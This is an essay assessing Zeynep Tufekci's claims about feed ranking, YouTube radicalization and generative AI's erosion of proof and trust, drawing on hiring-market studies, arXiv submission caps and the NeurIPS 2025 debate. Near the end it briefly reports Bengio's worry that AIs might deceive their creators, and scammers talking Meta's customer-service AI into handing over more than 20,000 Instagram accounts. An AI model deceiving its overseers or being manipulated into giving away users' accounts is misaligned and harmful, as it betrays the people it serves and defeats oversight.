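In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the effects of hostile political posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they read. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts down in some participants' feeds and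 added more of them to others' feeds for a week. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the recent rise in American polarization. But the extension had removed about 91% of the hostile posts to produce the two-degree gain, and the confidence interval nearly reached zero. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by four to five points out of 100, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

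So what people see can change how they feel about the other side, at least for a week. It is less clear whether X's ordinary ranking changes the mix of posts enough to have this effect, since Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect. Their result on policy attitudes is the best evidence that a commercial feed changes political opinions, but it comes from one platform in one summer.

None of these experiments can measure everything Tufekci has in mind. Each changed the feeds of at most a few thousand people or, in Meta's case, a sample of volunteers, and left everyone else's unchanged. If politicians and journalists learn to write angrier posts because ranking promotes them, the chronological feed gets angrier too, and researchers can't detect that change by comparing it with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues make this point about their own study. The experiments could therefore understate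 any damage, though this limitation is not evidence that damage occurred.

### The YouTube claim

Tufekci's most famous claim about ranking is that YouTube would offer people something more extreme than whatever they started with. She made it in March 2018, in a New York Times column that The Markup cites as "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer". Noahpinion's *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic* quotes her line that "you are never 'hard core' enough" for YouTube's recommendation algorithm. She relied partly on Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who had worked on the recommendations and found that they overwhelmingly favored inflammatory videos.

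Some early research supported her view. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes work by Ribeiro and colleagues, who traced people's comments over time and found that many moved from right-wing contrarian channels to far-right ones. The comments don't show whether recommendations caused this shift. Munger and Phillips replied that YouTube was serving an audience that already held such views, and Ledwich and Zaitsev argued that the recommendations favored mainstream media.

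In early 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", as Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* recounts. Later audits therefore tested a different system from the one Tufekci had described. The largest, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), used 100,000 sock puppets, automated accounts that pose as viewers. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology as the accounts followed them, but a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for accounts with right-wing viewing habits.

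A sock puppet shows what YouTube recommends, but real viewers can ignore the recommendations. They also often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a set of experiments published in 2025, found that watching recommended videos did little to polarize viewers, though radicalization in Tufekci's sense would presumably take longer than a short experiment.

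YouTube probably did recommend some bad channels to people already inclined toward them, so Noahpinion goes too far in calling the whole story of YouTube radicalization "panic-driven myth-making". But the stronger claim that YouTube turned ordinary viewers into extremists on a large scale has little support. Of the 23 studies that Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022) examined in *Systematic review*, 14 implicated YouTube's recommendations in leading people to problematic content, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate them. These counts don't settle the question, because Yesilada and Lewandowsky caution that researchers' models may not match how YouTube works.

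### Remedies and their costs

In her 2018 columns, Tufekci proposes changes to the companies more than to their feeds. According to an excerpt on the blog 512 Pixels, she writes in the April column that Facebook needs at least an ombudsman's office with "real teeth and power" to protect users from the company's worst impulses, and many more employees to keep the platform healthy. She would prefer that Facebook change its business model, either by choice or because regulators make the present one less profitable or even illegal by limiting how long it keeps data and how secretly it targets people. The December column, as summarized by the Berkman Klein Center, extends her criticism to Google and Twitter. In another column that winter, she favored small online payments, which would be one way to replace advertising money. She told FRONTLINE that merely breaking up Facebook could produce "five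 ruthless Facebooks" with the same incentives.

A person can object to secret profiling whether or not it changes votes, so the case for limits on data and targeting does not depend on the disputes over radicalization and polarization. But these limits might do little about ranking. A platform could still use recent data alone to rank posts by how many comments it expects them to get, and a subscription service would also want its customers to keep coming back.

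Changing the ranking itself involves harder choices. A chronological feed doesn't favor any opinion, but on Facebook and Instagram it showed people more untrustworthy content. When Milli and colleagues simulated ranking tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared.

Demoting hostile posts made people a little warmer toward their opponents, and Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement, which suggests that a platform could do it without losing much business. This is some evidence against Tufekci's view that the business model drives the problem, although a larger study might detect a loss. But one of the eight attitudes the researchers' system looked for was opposition to bipartisanship, which is a legitimate position in a democracy, so a company that demotes posts expressing it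 is taking a side.

Tufekci expected conflicts like these. She writes in the Wired essay that most remedies involve "huge trade-offs", which is why she leaves them to politics. She told FRONTLINE that the industry should also set its own standards.

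## What generative AI changes in the argument

Online fakery still took a good deal of human labor when Tufekci wrote her 2019 Wired column about dupes and cynics. Her examples included Russian bots posing as Americans and "intelligent assistants" that companies promoted as advanced AI while poorly paid people secretly operated them. Generative AI, meaning systems trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images, audio or video, reverses the second deception, because software can now pass for a person at almost no cost. Tufekci's recent work is mostly about how this affects trust.

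### From scarce attention to scarce credibility

In August 2025 the television host Chris Cuomo shared a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, that showed Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez giving a House speech she never gave. He deleted it after she rebuked him. Tufekci wrote about the episode in a New York Times column, which Simanaitis quotes at length in *Deepfake*. Tufekci starts from Herbert Simon's point that plentiful information makes attention scarce, and adds that easily generated information makes credibility scarce too. Photographs stopped being definite proof long ago, and audio is following them. Video lasted longest as proof because it was hard to fake. Someone who did not witness an event now has to find a reputable source, and Tufekci thinks the real difficulty is deciding who counts as one.

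Tufekci herself connects Simon's argument to credibility. She also told the University of Vermont's Brown in early 2024 that she wanted to apply the lessons of social media to AI. The link between her 2019 and 2025 columns is an inference, but both end with nearly the same main worry, which is who gets the power to impose order. In 2019 she worried that people tired of being cheated would welcome a strongman, and recalled the saying that under Kublai Khan a girl could carry gold safely across the realm. In 2025 she warned that unless people find ways to authenticate what they see, governments will "step right into the void", and that any not yet run by authoritarians probably soon will be.

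Her examples are much milder than this prediction. Ocasio-Cortez exposed the fake speech herself. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly knocked an estimated $500 billion off the value of the S&P 500, but the local fire department denied the story and the market recovered within minutes. Both fakes failed because a source that people still trusted contradicted them, and neither case shows that fakes change how people vote.

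### Difficulty as proof

Tufekci's broader theory, which she calls Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence, is that AI can change society without surpassing people if it is cheap, fast and adequate at scale. She presented it in a lecture at MIT in February 2025 and again that December at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) puts the NeurIPS crowd at nearly 10,000.

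According to the abstract of Tufekci's NeurIPS keynote, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, new technology makes difficult things easy and scarce things abundant. That may be good in the long run, but societies had come to rely on these difficulties "as mechanisms of proof, filtering, sorting and signaling", and those mechanisms fail when the difficulty disappears. The clearest case is proof of effort, the evidence of sincerity or skill that a piece of work gives because it was hard to make.

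She argues that people miss such effects because they compare a new technology with the thing it replaces. *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* (Klenske, 2025) reports her standard examples from a lecture to radiologists. The Catholic Church expected the printing press to produce more Latin Bibles and indulgences, but Martin Luther used it to print his pamphlets. People asked whether cars were faster than horses when they should have asked about the pollution and suburbs that 100,000 cars create but a single car does not.

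The abstract makes the stronger claim that the religious wars that followed the arrival of printing caused proportionally more deaths than all later major wars and pandemics combined. Even if that is right, princes also fought those wars over territory and power, so the death toll is a poor guide to the harm caused by making something easier to produce.

Effort can also matter because of what it does to the person making it. Teachers assign essays so that students practice thinking and writing, and Tufekci says of the student's struggle that "the pain is the point". She told Elon News Network that leaning on AI too early is like training for a marathon on rollerblades. This problem is separate from the loss of proof, because even a perfect detector of AI writing would only identify the students who had cheated, without making them practice.

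### The cover letter

Tufekci's own example of lost proof is the job application. According to The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks*, she said in the MIT lecture that the time an application takes acts as a filter, because people spend it only on jobs they care about. With a language model, an applicant can send tailored letters to hundreds of employers. Employers can screen them with another model, but the letters no longer differ in any way that matters.

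*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses a more exact version of this idea, which comes from the economist Michael Spence. It isn't enough for a letter to be hard to write. The letter is informative only if writing it takes good applicants less effort than bad ones. As an invented example, suppose that a job is worth $100 to an applicant and that a tailored letter raises the chance of being hired by five percentage points, so the letter is worth $5. A well-suited applicant can write it with $3 worth of time, while a poorly suited one would need $8 worth just to work out what the employer wants. Only the well-suited applicant writes one, so the employer can treat the letter as evidence of ability. If AI cuts both costs to a few cents, both applicants send a letter and the employer learns nothing from it.

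Galdin and Silbert tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for small online jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well applications were tailored to the job, and compared the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
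|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a clearly better-tailored letter (one standard deviation) | about $26 | about $15 |
| Whether tailoring predicted a completed job with a five-star rating | Yes | No detectable link |

Time spent on an application still predicted good work in the later period, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from the letters. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, the ones that took longer were less tailored. Before ChatGPT, the average applicant spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter, but that was enough for employers to sort applicants by.

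Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications on the same platform around the launch of the AI tool in April 2023. The jobs were in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. The link between a tailored letter and a callback (here, a private chat with the employer) weakened by 52%. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, though some of those may have been written with ChatGPT. Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, based on past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger.

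This is close to what Tufekci predicted. In a summary of her keynote, which Ingram quotes in *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman writes that when an old filter fails, employers may fall back on the prestige of a candidate's institution or on connections. Reviews of past work are better evidence than either, but they also disadvantage newcomers, who don't have any.

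It is less clear how much damage the change did. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carry no information, and found that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these shifts in actual hiring. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled and completed. That doesn't rule out the simulated result, since weaker workers could be filling the same number of jobs, perhaps with AI compensating for their lower ability. But the market seems to have replaced one filter with another within months, without the chaos that Tufekci expects. Cui and colleagues caution that the effects could be worse in college admissions and first jobs, where there are no reviews to fall back on.

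### Too many papers

Scientific publishing offers a second test. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv, a free website, usually before any journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from October 1 nobody could submit more than two papers a month. Boboris explained that there used to be a "practical limit" on how fast people could produce papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded it, but AI has put that limit in doubt. Tufekci makes a similar argument in her lectures.

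Monthly submissions roughly doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569, then nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363. In the last month of that period, the site also received almost 9,000 support tickets. It had already tried another replacement filter in computer science by requiring peer review for review articles and position papers. According to The Decoder, moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion.

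The cap did not bring the total down. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October. One month is too short to judge the policy, since the number might have risen further without it. But the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so members of a large collaboration can get around it by taking turns submitting.

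Avasthi (2026), a scientist who disclosed that she wrote her criticism with help from Anthropic's model Claude, objects to the cap itself. She argues that AI removed a limit on how fast people can do science, and that arXiv has put it back by policy, at a level set by how much its volunteers can read. As her objection suggests, AI produces both careless papers and good research done faster, and the submission figures don't distinguish between them. A cap doesn't restore proof of effort either, because a person can submit two papers a month whether they are good or worthless. It rations the moderators' attention, so the problem is still the one Simon described in 1971, that attention is scarce.

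### Surveillance, signatures and locked-up models

Tufekci told the radiologists that some teachers have found a cruder replacement, requiring students to write their essays on camera. Her nightmare, which she described as "less Terminator and more Big Brother", is the same solution on a larger scale. She fears that if people can no longer believe video, images or testimony, they may accept constant, centralized surveillance as the only remaining proof.

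In a London lecture in June 2026, described in Fulbright UK's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), Tufekci gave the example of iris scans used to prove that a user is human. A handful of technology companies would then hold billions of people's biometric records. Her fear is speculative, but companies and governments have a clear incentive to become the ones who verify what is real, because everyone needs that verification.

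She would prefer cryptography. The 2025 column lists several promising tools without explaining them, but the basic idea is that a camera could hold a secret key in its hardware and use it to sign each video. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the file came from such a camera and that nobody had altered it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which are also on her list, let a person prove one fact without revealing others, so a protester could show that a genuine camera had recorded a video without revealing whose camera it was. In a March 2026 lecture, reported in Elon University's *Zeynep Tufekci encourages Elon students to ask ‘tough questions’ about artificial intelligence*, she said that verification must be compatible with privacy and democracy, and this approach would meet that condition. She admits that the technologies are barely developed. Even when they are finished,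 a signed video could still show a staged event, and viewers might start to dismiss real footage that has no signature.

Tufekci doubts that powerful models can be kept out of the wrong hands. She called the hope of keeping such a tool to oneself "the most naïve thought in all of history." At MIT she pointed out that nuclear weapons spread despite American secrecy, even though making them requires enrichment facilities, whereas anyone who has a language model's code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) can copy it.

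This argument is convincing for models that anyone can download, but weaker for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, at least until someone steals it or a competitor catches up. The nuclear comparison doesn't help her much either, because imperfect restrictions can still delay a technology's spread for a long time. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eight decades of efforts to restrict them.

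Her argument also doesn't rule out regulating how companies use AI. The Tech reported that she doubted regulation would work in the long run, but in London she urged governments to impose guardrails and complained of "digital pollution" that companies don't have to clean up. She warned against copying Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, which she thinks reduces a public problem to individual consent. Either she has become more hopeful about regulation, or she always meant to separate controlling who has a model from controlling what businesses do with it, which is the easier position to defend.

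### The dispute over AGI

Tufekci aimed her keynote at people who prioritize artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. She thinks optimists and pessimists are both wrong to treat its arrival as the decisive moment. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, also spoke at the conference. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes an account by The Atlantic's Alex Reisner, in which Bengio worried that AIs might deceive their creators and that people who control very powerful AIs could use them to influence public opinion. Bengio put the catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away. Reisner complained that Bengio had not mentioned the fake videos already affecting public debate.

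A man in Tufekci's audience objected that he and others in the field knew about the problems of trust and truth. She replied that she mostly heard AI people talk about mass unemployment or extinction. Reisner suspected both were right, because many developers work on the tangible problems while the public conversation is about imagined ones.

Tufekci is probably right that the damage to trust comes first, but that doesn't answer Bengio. An early harm doesn't make a later, larger one less likely, and three years is not long to prepare. She would need to show that AGI is unlikely or far off to establish that it is the wrong thing to worry about, and she relies on her view of what the models are to do so.

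She set out that view in a New York Times column of June 30, 2026, excerpted in *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I* (Simanaitis, 2026). In London she had called AI "a useful toaster" that companies sell as "a human on a chip". In the column, she argues that language models do not reason and "can only assess which answers are probable", given their training data. Her main example is Meta's AI customer service, which scammers talked into handing over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts, including that of the Obama White House. She thinks the technology was working as designed. She makes an exception for coding and any other work that an automated process can definitively check, but thinks most jobs, from surgery to teaching fourth grade, cannot be checked this way.

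Tufekci's toaster comparison was already out of date when she made it. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). Tufekci could reply that mathematics falls under her exception because a computer can check a formal proof, but a checker only rejects wrong proofs. The model still had to find the right one, which no mathematician had written down for it to repeat. Whether that counts as reasoning is unsettled, according to Quanta, but the answer matters less than she suggests. A system trained to produce probable answers can evidently also produce correct ones that nobody knew, so we can't tell from its training what it will be unable to do.

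Her exception is also larger than she suggests. It covers programming and much of mathematics, and so a good part of the work of building better AI. If AI speeds up that work, its weakness at customer service today is poor evidence of how long that weakness will last.

The Instagram case is better evidence for her argument about scale. Con artists fool human support staff too, but a human agent who gives away an account has made one mistake. A trick that works on an automated agent can work thousands of times before anyone stops it, whether or not the agent can reason.

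Most of Tufekci's argument about scale requires AI to be only good enough, so it would still hold if AI became much better. More capable systems would also make harder work less reliable as proof of ability. A new theorem, for example, used to be strong evidence of a mathematician's talent and is now weaker evidence. But her reason for telling people to worry less about AGI would no longer hold.

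More capable AI could also provide better filters than the ones it destroys. If an AI can set every applicant a short trial task and grade the results, an employer has little need for cover letters. But applicants could also use AI to do the task. If the AI did it well enough, the employer might wonder whether to hire a person at all, which is the worry about employment that Tufekci thinks gets too much attention.
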